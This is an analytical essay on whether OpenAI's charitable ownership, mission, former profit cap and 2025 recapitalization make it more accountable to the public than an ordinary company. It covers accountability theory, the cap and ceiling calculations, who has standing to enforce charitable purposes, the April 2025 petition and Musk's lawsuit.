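# Whether OpenAI's structure and mission make it more accountable to the public than an ordinary company

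## OpenAI's structure since 2015 and what accountability means

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. A group that included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk started it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has since become one of the most valuable private companies in the world and has changed its legal form twice, but a charity still controls it. The question is whether the charity and the mission make OpenAI more accountable to the public than an ordinary company, meaning a for-profit corporation with no charitable owner and no public purpose in its charter.

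Altman began a May 2025 letter to employees, published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), with the sentence "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." Later in the letter, he promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." The same day, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman said that easier access to capital would help OpenAI make acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do." These statements are consistent, since a company can raise money in the normal way and still have an unusual owner or purpose. But as OpenAI's funding becomes more like an ordinary company's, it matters more who can hold OpenAI to its purpose.

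Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, replied that nonprofit control had already failed to uphold OpenAI's mission. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he added that OpenAI had rushed risky technology to market "far more so" than Microsoft and Google since November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Weissman is an advocate, and his statement offered no measurements. Still, the charge is serious because, if true, it would mean that OpenAI had behaved worse than its ordinary rivals despite its unusual structure.

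### Three structures

From 2015 to 2019 OpenAI was simply a charity, controlled by its board of directors. Like any charity, it had no shareholders, so nobody owned it. Nobody could take profits out of it either, because a charity has to spend any surplus on its purpose, and donors get no return. Profit hardly came up at the time. Altman recalls in the letter that the founders had no products or business model in mind.

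In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale. It was called a "capped-profit company" because investors and employees could own a financial interest in the business, but their returns were capped, and the surplus was to go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control, although the nonprofit's financial interest was mainly in whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps. Microsoft, the largest backer, did not control the company, even though it invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had the biggest claim on the profits, at about 49 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

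OpenAI's first plan for replacing this arrangement would have ended the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it announced that a new corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had objected to the restructuring, compares the December 2024 plan with what OpenAI did in the end.

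The third structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI completed what it calls its recapitalization. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. All shareholders, including the Foundation, share in the company's gains in proportion to their stock, with no cap. But only the Foundation holds special voting rights, which OpenAI's *Our structure* says let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time.

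OpenAI's form as a public benefit corporation is less rare than the charity above it. Fortune mentions Amalgamated Bank and the education platform Coursera as other examples of such corporations, and Altman's letter adds the outdoor clothing maker Patagonia and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The law also gives these companies considerable freedom, since each defines its own public benefit when it incorporates. If OpenAI's structure makes it more accountable than its competitors, the charity is more likely to be the reason.

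### Who holds the shares now

OpenAI published a full breakdown of its ownership at the recapitalization, and its announcement with Microsoft included a value for Microsoft's stake. Later figures are less complete. They come from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026), and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, which announced a funding round in 2026.

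| Holder | At the recapitalization, October 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant | Worth over $180 billion (2026 funding round) |
| Microsoft | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | About 25% (June 2026) |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment group | Part of the 47% below | Roughly 13% (November 2026) |
| Current and former employees and all other investors | 47%, including SoftBank | |

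The warrant is a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26 percent stake dates from 2025 and has probably fallen since. Microsoft's stake fell by about two percentage points as OpenAI raised new money, and the same new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake unless it bought some or had protection against dilution. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion in new funding at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Dilution need not weaken the Foundation's control of the board, because its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake.

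The recapitalization also made the Foundation very rich on paper. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By year's end it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the business and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the newspaper's report, says the Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

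Most of the Foundation's wealth is stock in the company it controls, so it cannot give that money away immediately. When OpenAI described the new arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether this was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes him as saying that the big question now is accountability.

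### What accountability means

People use "accountability" for almost any quality they want in an institution, such as openness, fairness, good management or consideration. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

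Every part of this is necessary. There is no obligation if the actor is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, and no forum if it speaks to the world at large and nobody in particular can answer back. Scholars have disagreed about whether the relationship needs sanctions. Bovens concludes that it does, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely passing on information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not be a fine. A forced resignation, a blocked decision or bad publicity is enough, and some other body may impose it. An ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement still counts if a parliament can act on the findings. Later work, such as *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, keeps the same outline, going from explanation, through questioning and judgment, to consequences.

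Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition allows the actor to be any organisation, so it can apply to OpenAI even though OpenAI is not a public authority. A ministry owes an account because voters and their representatives delegated power to it. Nobody delegated power to OpenAI in that sense, so anyone who says that it owes the public an account has to find another reason. Much of the disagreement is about whether its charitable origin and its mission provide one.

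The narrow definition also keeps accountability apart from three things that are easy to confuse with it.

Responsibility here means a company's willingness to act fairly and take other people's interests seriously. A company can be responsible even if nobody is in a position to demand an explanation from it, and a court that is about to fine an irresponsible company is holding it accountable. When Altman writes in the letter that OpenAI's commitment to safety grows stronger as AI accelerates, he is claiming that the company is responsible. The claim may well be sincere, but it doesn't give anyone the right to check whether it is true.

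Transparency means that outsiders can get information. Bovens treats it as a very important precondition for accountability but not as accountability itself, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. For example, anyone who reads the newspaper report on the Foundation's tax filing can learn what the charity's stake was worth, but a reader troubled by the figures cannot summon the directors to explain them. The filing contributes to accountability when it reaches someone who can require that explanation.

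Control is the power to direct what someone does, by orders, money or rules. Accountability is one kind of control, as Bovens puts it, but much control involves no explaining. The Foundation's right to replace OpenAI Group's directors is control. It also works as accountability if the Foundation asks those directors to justify their decisions, judges their answers and is prepared to act on them. That is harder to imagine when most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement of October 2025, describes the resulting structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." Even if that is true, it describes who directs the company and to what end, and a company could be governed that way without answering to any outsider.

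Control and accountability are harder to distinguish when an actor changes course because it expects a bad verdict. Bovens treats accountability as looking back at past conduct, but allows that actors anticipate judgment and adjust. OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge looks like an example. The company discussed its plan with two officials who could have challenged it in court, and dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Outsiders can't tell how much the officials' powers influenced the decision compared with the civic leaders whom OpenAI also credits.

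"Accountable to the public" is a slightly awkward phrase, because the public is seldom a forum. Bovens notes that when institutions try to answer directly to citizens and interest groups, they often have no clearly defined body to report to, and often no one has the power to judge them and impose sanctions. Accountability to the public mostly works through a chain, as when civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. In OpenAI's case, OpenAI Group would answer to the Foundation, the Foundation to an attorney general, and the attorney general to the governor or the voters of one state. If any link is weak, the public gets little accountability, whatever OpenAI's mission.

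### The ordinary company as a baseline

An ordinary company is already accountable to many people. Its shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for breaching their duties. Its contract partners can enforce their contracts. Customers, employees and people the company has injured can take it to court. Regulators enforce tax, competition, consumer and securities law, and they can demand documents and impose penalties. The press and customers add informal pressure. Because OpenAI shares these legal duties with every other company, it counts as more accountable only if it must give someone an account that an ordinary company would not have to give, or a fuller one.

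OpenAI might also be less accountable than an ordinary company in some respects. An ordinary company's shareholders choose its board. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group and SoftBank roughly an eighth, but neither appoints any directors, because the Foundation appoints all of them. The structure makes room for a public purpose partly by taking power from investors. Whether the public gains what the investors lose depends on whether someone holds the Foundation to account. If nobody does, the directors face one fewer check than those of an ordinary company.

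Four questions help to compare one accountability relationship with another:

1. Who may ask OpenAI for an account?
2. On what ground may they ask?
3. What must OpenAI show them?
4. What can follow if the answer is bad?

These questions are close to the ones Bovens uses to sort types of accountability: to whom, by whom, about what, and why. Here, consequences get a separate question because they are so often in doubt for OpenAI. It still matters who must give the account, because the Foundation and OpenAI Group are separate legal persons with different duties. A demand that has a sound legal basis against a charity may have none against the corporation it controls.

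What someone can demand of OpenAI, and what they can do if it fails them, depends heavily on their relationship to the company. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, sells it services and receives part of its revenue. It recorded $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. As a contract partner, Microsoft can ask about whatever the contract covers and sue if OpenAI does not perform. This is strong accountability, but it is the kind any company owes its contract partners, and it has no particular connection to whether AGI benefits humanity. A ChatGPT subscriber who believes that OpenAI has abandoned its mission is complaining about the very thing that is supposed to set the company apart. But a subscription gives them little basis for demanding an explanation, and about all they can do is cancel.

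### Three different claims

The claim that OpenAI is more accountable than an ordinary company can mean that the law treats it differently, that people watch it more closely, or that it ought to meet a higher standard. People often conflate these meanings, but each requires different evidence.

Whether the law treats OpenAI differently from an ordinary company depends on the terms of the relevant statutes, charters and agreements, and on who can enforce them. Not For Private Gain, for instance, gives weight to the fact that the attorneys general required most of the improvements in the final restructuring. OpenAI cannot weaken those without risking legal action, whereas a company that only describes its good intentions on its website can usually change the description freely.

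There are signs that people watch OpenAI more closely than an ordinary company. Eyes on OpenAI formed after the company explored ending nonprofit control, and the New York Times looked for the Foundation's tax return. But OpenAI also makes one of the best-known products in the world and is seeking investors at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. A company like that would attract reporters and campaigners under any legal structure, so the attention alone can't show that the structure causes it.

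Whether OpenAI should meet a higher standard is a moral and political question that no statute settles. One might think it should because it took charitable donations, made public promises, or has dangerous technology, though the last reason would apply equally to Google. The law might require too little of OpenAI, and the public might focus on the wrong things.

Weissman's complaint of May 2025 draws on more than one of these claims. The charge that nonprofit control had failed the mission rests on a purpose that OpenAI adopted and Microsoft and Google did not. The charge that OpenAI took more risks than those two companies rests on a standard of safety that applies to all three and has nothing to do with charities. Either charge could be true without the other. OpenAI could, for example, have been exactly as careful as Google and still have betrayed its mission.

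## The profit cap and the public's claim on the surplus

Between 2019 and October 2025, the clearest difference between OpenAI's business and an ordinary company was a limit on how much its investors could earn. Anything above the limit was to go to the nonprofit and so, at least in principle, to the public.

### How the cap worked

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, each investor signed an agreement that capped their return at a multiple of the money they invested (OpenAI, 2019). Any returns beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, which OpenAI justified by the risk they were taking. Later investors would negotiate their own multiples, which OpenAI expected to be lower.

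An investor who put $10 million into the first round, the sum TechCrunch used to explain the cap at the time, could receive at most $1 billion.

| What the $10 million stake grows to | Investor, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Investor, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (50 times) | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
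| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |

If the stake grows 1,000-fold, $9 billion goes to the nonprofit with the cap and to the investor without it. The Foundation still gains when the company grows, but only through its own shares.

Some early investors would probably have reached the cap of 100 times their investment. Vinod Khosla's firm invested $50 million when OpenAI was valued at $1 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, so its ceiling would have been $5 billion. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Even if later share sales had reduced the firm's stake by four fifths, the stake's value would have grown about 170-fold. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, and a court document listed a "target redemption value" of $2 billion for its stake. The Next Web reported this as the stake's current value, but it is almost certainly the ceiling, because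 it is exactly 100 times the investment.

### Lower ceilings that rose every year

Later ceilings were much lower. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a post that collected the public evidence, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". He was apparently talking about new investments. The best figures for this period came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that put the company's ceiling at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times the amount invested.

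Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion, enough for everyone to reach their caps, before there was any surplus. The nonprofit had a small capped share of that amount. In 2019 it had transferred intellectual property valued at $60.8 million to the business, and in return it could receive up to $6.08 billion, also 100 times its contribution. It would therefore get about 2.2 percent of the first $275 billion and all of the surplus. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's.

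The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the ceilings would also rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, and the trial evidence confirmed this for Microsoft. At that rate, a ceiling of $92 billion would reach about $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten, before the inflation adjustment that the terms also allowed. If OpenAI's value had grown by less than 20 percent a year, the ceilings would have outpaced it and the surplus would have shrunk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in court that the return could just as easily have been zero. That was a fair point about the risk in 2019, but a weaker defence of a ceiling that kept rising after ChatGPT had succeeded.

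The phrase "capped-profit company" meant little unless one knew how high the cap was. OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk on the stand that he had earlier accepted a for-profit business as long as investors' profits were capped. According to Fortune (2026), Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is."

### A share of the gains without a right to ask

The cap determined who would get the money, but accountability, in the sense used here, also requires someone who can question OpenAI and act if the answer is inadequate. The nonprofit held the claim to the surplus, and members of the public had no claim they could enforce themselves. If the nonprofit allowed investors too high a cap, it was generally up to an attorney general, as supervisor of charitable assets, to object on the public's behalf.

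The public did not know the terms either, because OpenAI had still not disclosed the cap's details when it ended. Not For Private Gain objected to this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The $275 billion figure became public about six months later, because Musk had sued. Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the nonprofit was protecting its claim.

OpenAI allowed only directors without a financial stake in the business to vote on payouts to investors and employees, or on other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This internal safeguard made it harder for directors to enrich themselves, but it gave outsiders no say in those decisions.

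The cap could also have helped the public by giving investors who reached it less reason to press for further profits, since they would gain nothing from them. But below the ceiling, an investor in OpenAI had the same reason to want profits as an investor in any other company. Most of the money came in at lower multiples, but on much larger sums, and the ceilings rose every year, so Microsoft might not have reached its ceiling for a long time.

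The nonprofit might also never receive any money from its claim. OpenAI told investors that it had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. That protected the mission from impatient investors, but it meant the nonprofit might wait indefinitely. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return showed net assets of about $14 million at the end of 2024, after almost six years of the cap, down from $21 million a year earlier.

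### What the Foundation received instead

In the recapitalization, the nonprofit gave up its claim on the surplus in exchange for the warrant and its 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, a source told The Information that the warrant could bring the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion.

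The Foundation now receives more than it would have under the 2023 terms if OpenAI is ordinarily successful, but less if its success is extraordinary. Under those terms, it would have received about $2 of every $100 paid out below the profit ceilings and all $100 above them. It now receives about $26 of every $100 at every level, though this amount falls as OpenAI issues new shares.

Let V be the total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners, and T the sum of all the ceilings. If V is larger than T, the old terms gave the nonprofit 0.022T + (V − T), and the new ones give it 0.26V. The old claim is therefore worth more than the new stake when V is more than roughly 1.32 times T.

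| Time of the payout | Combined ceilings (T) | Payout above which the old claim was better |
|---|---|---|
| Before any yearly increase | $275 billion | About $363 billion |
| After five increases of 20% | About $684 billion | About $904 billion |
| After ten increases of 20% | About $1.7 trillion | About $2.25 trillion |

This assumes one large payout and ceilings that all rise together. It leaves out the warrant, dilution and everyone who invested after the 2023 agreement. Still, it shows why the yearly increase mattered so much. The longer OpenAI took to pay its investors, the more successful it had to be before the public's old claim was worth more than its new one.

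The Foundation's stake has risen in value so far. Its tax filing listed $167 billion as the value at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 quoted by Slashdot. By May 2026, the equity alone was approaching $200 billion, according to testimony from OpenAI's representatives.

Much less has reached anyone outside. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, although it did not have the shares for most of that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026). OpenAI also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and what it calls AI resilience, but did not say at the time when it would spend the money.

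### Whether the price was fair

Critics say that the nonprofit gave up an unlimited claim on the surplus for far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He estimated that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the business, before counting the surplus. His argument about control seems overstated for the final deal, because the Foundation gave up some control but kept the power to appoint the directors.

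The argument about the surplus is stronger. Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Ten years of increases would have raised the 2023 ceilings to about $1.7 trillion, leaving the nonprofit with around $29 trillion, compared with about $8 trillion from a 26 percent stake. These figures are too speculative for a charity to budget around, but OpenAI created the cap for this kind of outcome. Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have that.

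OpenAI replied that the old structure made it hard to raise enough money for its mission. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California's attorney general, said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. A larger claim on a company that falls behind its rivals could well be worth less than a smaller claim on one that keeps up. OpenAI also said that the shares and the warrant position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

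Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disputed the need to remove the caps, arguing that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really constrain fundraising. That is convincing for the first round, but new investors in 2025 were not being offered returns of up to 100 times their money. On the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Obsolete reported that investors had agreed to the restructuring in return for the end of the caps, and that SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

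It is less clear what the investors' demands prove, because they might have objected to the cap, to the charity's control, or to a financial interest that was hard to understand. OpenAI's lawyers stressed the last of these, saying that the structure lacked "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Fortune (2025) reported that the 2019 partnership with Microsoft had also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital, so some of the trouble was unrelated to the cap.

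OpenAI's case for removing the cap is also in tension with itself. A cap should deter investors only if they think they might reach it, and in that case the nonprofit's claim on the surplus was valuable and should have fetched a high price. Altman said the cap made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition does make an enormous surplus less likely, but it also makes the cap less of an obstacle to investors. The complexity of the terms is a better reason, though OpenAI could perhaps have simplified them and kept a cap.

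In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, Weissman argued that the business should pay at least the difference between its value without the cap and its value with it. He thought this might well exceed the $100 billion then on offer. He noted that the company's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, and attributed much of the rise to the expected change in structure. But he gave no estimate of the value with the cap, and ChatGPT's growth must explain a good deal of the increase.

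Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends heavily on terms that OpenAI has kept private. If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion, the value that the recapitalization implied, under the $275 billion of ceilings described at trial, the nonprofit's old claim would have brought it about $231 billion, far more than the $130 billion it received. But by Obsolete's account, OpenAI might have had to repay other investors $26.6 billion if the caps had stayed. If those investors had a ceiling of seven times their investment, like Microsoft's, they would have collected another $186 billion before any surplus arose. The nonprofit would then have received only about $45 billion, which makes the $130 billion look generous.

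Neither figure is a proper valuation. The $500 billion was a price for shares without a cap, and the old claim also had value because it could have led to much larger payouts later. A fair judgment would require the full list of caps and OpenAI's own projections, and the public has neither. An estimate that Musk's side offered at trial is not a substitute for them.

 

Musk's damages expert put the alleged wrongful gains of OpenAI and Microsoft at $79 billion to $135 billion, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy whose own expert testified in rebuttal. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore did not settle what the surplus was worth.

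### Who should hold the money

Even if the price is fair, someone has to decide who should receive it. California faced this question in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. In the largest case, Blue Cross of California had moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint. When Blue Cross finished converting in 1996, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Much of this was WellPoint stock, which the foundations sold over the following years. They had their own boards, and after selling the stock they had no financial stake in WellPoint.

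The OpenAI Foundation received about 40 times as much, before inflation, but it is far less independent. It shares nearly all its directors with the company, and its wealth rises and falls with the company's stock. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this worse, because it rewards a tenfold rise in the stock within 15 years and so encourages speed where caution might serve the public better.

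But copying the health insurers completely would have had a serious drawback, because their conversions left no charity in control of the business. If OpenAI had done the same, the public would have had a rich, independent foundation and an AI company with no charitable owner. OpenAI proposed something close to this in December 2024.

Public Citizen's first choice was to dissolve the nonprofit, but its letter also offered a compromise in which OpenAI's nonprofit could keep control while the payment for the lost surplus went to new, independent charities. Weissman warned that otherwise the company would answer to its own nonprofit "and almost no one else". A separate charity with a quarter of the shares would have been a large outside shareholder, with its own reasons to question the directors and no seats on their board. The final deal gave both the shares and the control to the Foundation.

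## Who may enforce a charity's purpose

The Foundation holds both the shares and the control, so it matters who can make it use them for its mission. Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who breach their duties, but nobody can sue the company for failing to benefit humanity. A charity's purpose, however, is legally binding, and public officials can enforce it. This is the clearest legal difference between OpenAI and an ordinary company, but the obligation applies directly only to the Foundation, and very few people can enforce it.

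### Property tied to a purpose

When a charity accepts money or property, the law treats the charity as holding it in a charitable trust for the purpose stated in its founding documents. The directors decide how to pursue that purpose, but they may not take the property for themselves or use it for another good cause.

California's courts have applied this strictly. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025), a petition about OpenAI from a group of Californian charity and labour leaders, gives an example. In 1977 a court ruled that a corporation that had run a hospital for many years could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead. The judges said that whether the clinics were a good idea was not the issue.

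OpenAI's nonprofit accepted the same kind of restriction in 2015. Its certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its purposes and ruled out any private gain from its income or assets. The purpose was to fund the development of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to "seek to open source" that technology (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable". In 2020 the nonprofit changed its purpose to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The petitioners took the new wording from a brief that Delaware's attorney general had filed in Musk's lawsuit.

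Read literally, OpenAI's mission makes everyone a beneficiary of its charity, which is why no beneficiary can easily enforce it. If a trustee squanders money meant for two grandchildren, the grandchildren can sue. All of humanity can't organize to bring a lawsuit, and if each person could sue separately, the charity would face billions of possible plaintiffs who want different things. Under the law, the attorney general acts for them instead.

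In California, the attorney general's powers come partly from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers California charities and out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in the state. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but it has its headquarters in California and registered with the state's charity registry in 2017. The attorney general may investigate whether a charity covered by the act is carrying out its purpose, order people to testify under oath and hand over records, and go to court to protect the charity's assets. The attorney general can also summon companies and individuals outside the charity, which could include OpenAI Group's executives as well as the Foundation's directors.

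California's attorney general can ask the Foundation whether it is doing what its founders set it up to do. Regulators can also demand documents from an ordinary company, but they do so to find out whether it broke a law, for example by misleading investors.

### Who else can sue

In California, who has standing, the legal right to bring a claim, depends on the kind of claim. A statute lists who may sue over self-dealing, where a director has a material financial interest in one of the charity's transactions. If someone other than the attorney general sues, the attorney general must also be a party. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that list to Musk in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and separately considered whether a donor could sue for breach of a charitable trust.

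| Who wants to sue | Can they? | In OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | California and Delaware both reviewed the restructuring |
| Director or officer of the charity | Yes | Nearly all the Foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board |
| Current member of the charity | Yes, in the charity's name | Musk had been a member, but left in 2018 |
| Relator, a person whom the attorney general authorises to sue | Yes, with that permission | California refused Musk |
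| Donor | Sometimes | The judge let Musk's claim go ahead |
| ChatGPT user or other member of the public | No | Can only ask an attorney general to act |

Courts disagree about whether donors may sue to enforce a charity's purpose. An influential older summary of American trust law excluded them, on the view that a gift no longer belongs to the giver. The newer version allows the settlor, the person who set up the trust, to sue. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version and accepted his standing as a settlor for the purposes of her ruling. But she dismissed his self-dealing claim because he was no longer a member and was not otherwise among the people the statute allows to bring one.

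These rules allow insiders, and at best donors, to sue. Insiders are the most likely to know about a breach, but they may also have approved it.

### The petition of April 2025

The petitioners wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. They included the heads of the San Francisco Foundation and the California Endowment, which was itself created with the proceeds of Blue Cross's conversion. They asked Bonta to sue on the public's behalf. Their argument went roughly as follows:

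1. California may act, because the nonprofit built up its assets there.
2. Everything the nonprofit owned, including its intellectual property and the research organisation it had built, was tied to its charitable purpose.
3. In 2019 it moved most of this into the capped-profit company, which was acceptable only because the nonprofit's board kept control.
4. That control failed in November 2023, when staff and investors got the board's dismissal of Altman reversed.
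5. By dropping its open-source commitment in 2020, the nonprofit had diverted charitable assets for private benefit.
6. The December 2024 plan would remove what control was left.
7. Private investors were gaining so much that the nonprofit no longer met the conditions of its federal tax exemption.

They concluded that Bonta should investigate, ask a court to halt the restructuring, and have the assets transferred to independent charities. They wanted any valuation to include the value of control and to be at least the $97.4 billion that Musk and other investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets that February.

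OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That announcement removed the sixth premise and much of the urgency. OpenAI said it also undermined the proposed remedies, because there was no reason to put a price on control that the nonprofit was keeping. OpenAI noted that the health insurers of the 1990s were converting outright, and that the state had relied on a statute about health facilities in those cases.

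The most important disagreement was about what the charitable assets were. OpenAI said they were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the capped-profit company. It argued that the nonprofit had diverted nothing, because it had exchanged its earlier assets for those interests in 2019 at a value based on an independent valuation. OpenAI's lawyers added that the cases cited in the petition involved conduct such as fraudulent telemarketing and a charity giving its property to its own members for nothing.

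OpenAI treats the 2019 transfer as an ordinary sale. If a charity sells a building at a fair price, it must spend the money on its purpose, but the buyer can do what it likes with the building. On this view, the company owns ChatGPT free of any charitable trust, while the Foundation's obligations cover its shares, its warrant and its power to choose directors. The petitioners thought the obligations also covered products developed with the nonprofit's original resources. OpenAI's view seems closer to how the law treats ordinary sales, but it depends on whether the price was fair. The petitioners asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit had negotiated at arm's length.

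They also complained that the nonprofit should have reported the 2019 transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI said that it had, but it cited an annual registration report dated November 2020. That was about 20 months after OpenAI announced the new company, too late for the state to object before the transfer.

OpenAI did not answer the fifth premise, about open source. The original promise was weak, since the nonprofit only had to "seek" to publish its technology "when applicable", and the petitioners conceded that there are good arguments against publishing powerful AI. But if the reasoning in the hospital case applies, money that donors gave under the old purpose would still be tied to it, even if the new purpose was better.

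The tax argument was weaker. OpenAI pointed out that charities can own businesses that make money for other people, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser. It said the tax question was for the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and that Bonta's office had recently told Musk the same. OpenAI denied that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 for financial reasons, and said it had since added independent directors. It declined to argue about California's authority while cooperating with both states.

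The petitioners had no right to a decision from Attorney General Bonta. He had already opened an investigation when they wrote, and it ended in October 2025 with an agreement they could not enforce. They had asked good questions, and OpenAI had answered most of them, but it addressed its letter to Bonta, who, unlike the petitioners, had power over the organization.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk got further than the petitioners because he had given OpenAI money. The figure used at trial was about $38 million, while the 2025 ruling put it at over $44 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024, and at one point the case had 26 claims. Musk's lawyers listed Bonta as a defendant because he had not responded to their attempts to make him a plaintiff. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that the judge dismissed some of the claims, including those alleging racketeering.

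Two claims were central at trial. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust, saying that he had donated to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had used the charity to build a business instead. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he told the jury the case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He also claimed unjust enrichment, saying that Altman and Brockman had profited unfairly from using the charity this way, and accused Microsoft of helping them to breach the trust.

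**The request to stop the restructuring.** In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion until the trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, calling his chances on this claim "a toss-up". Musk had no contract or gift document that set conditions, only emails and social media posts. In one exchange from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself.

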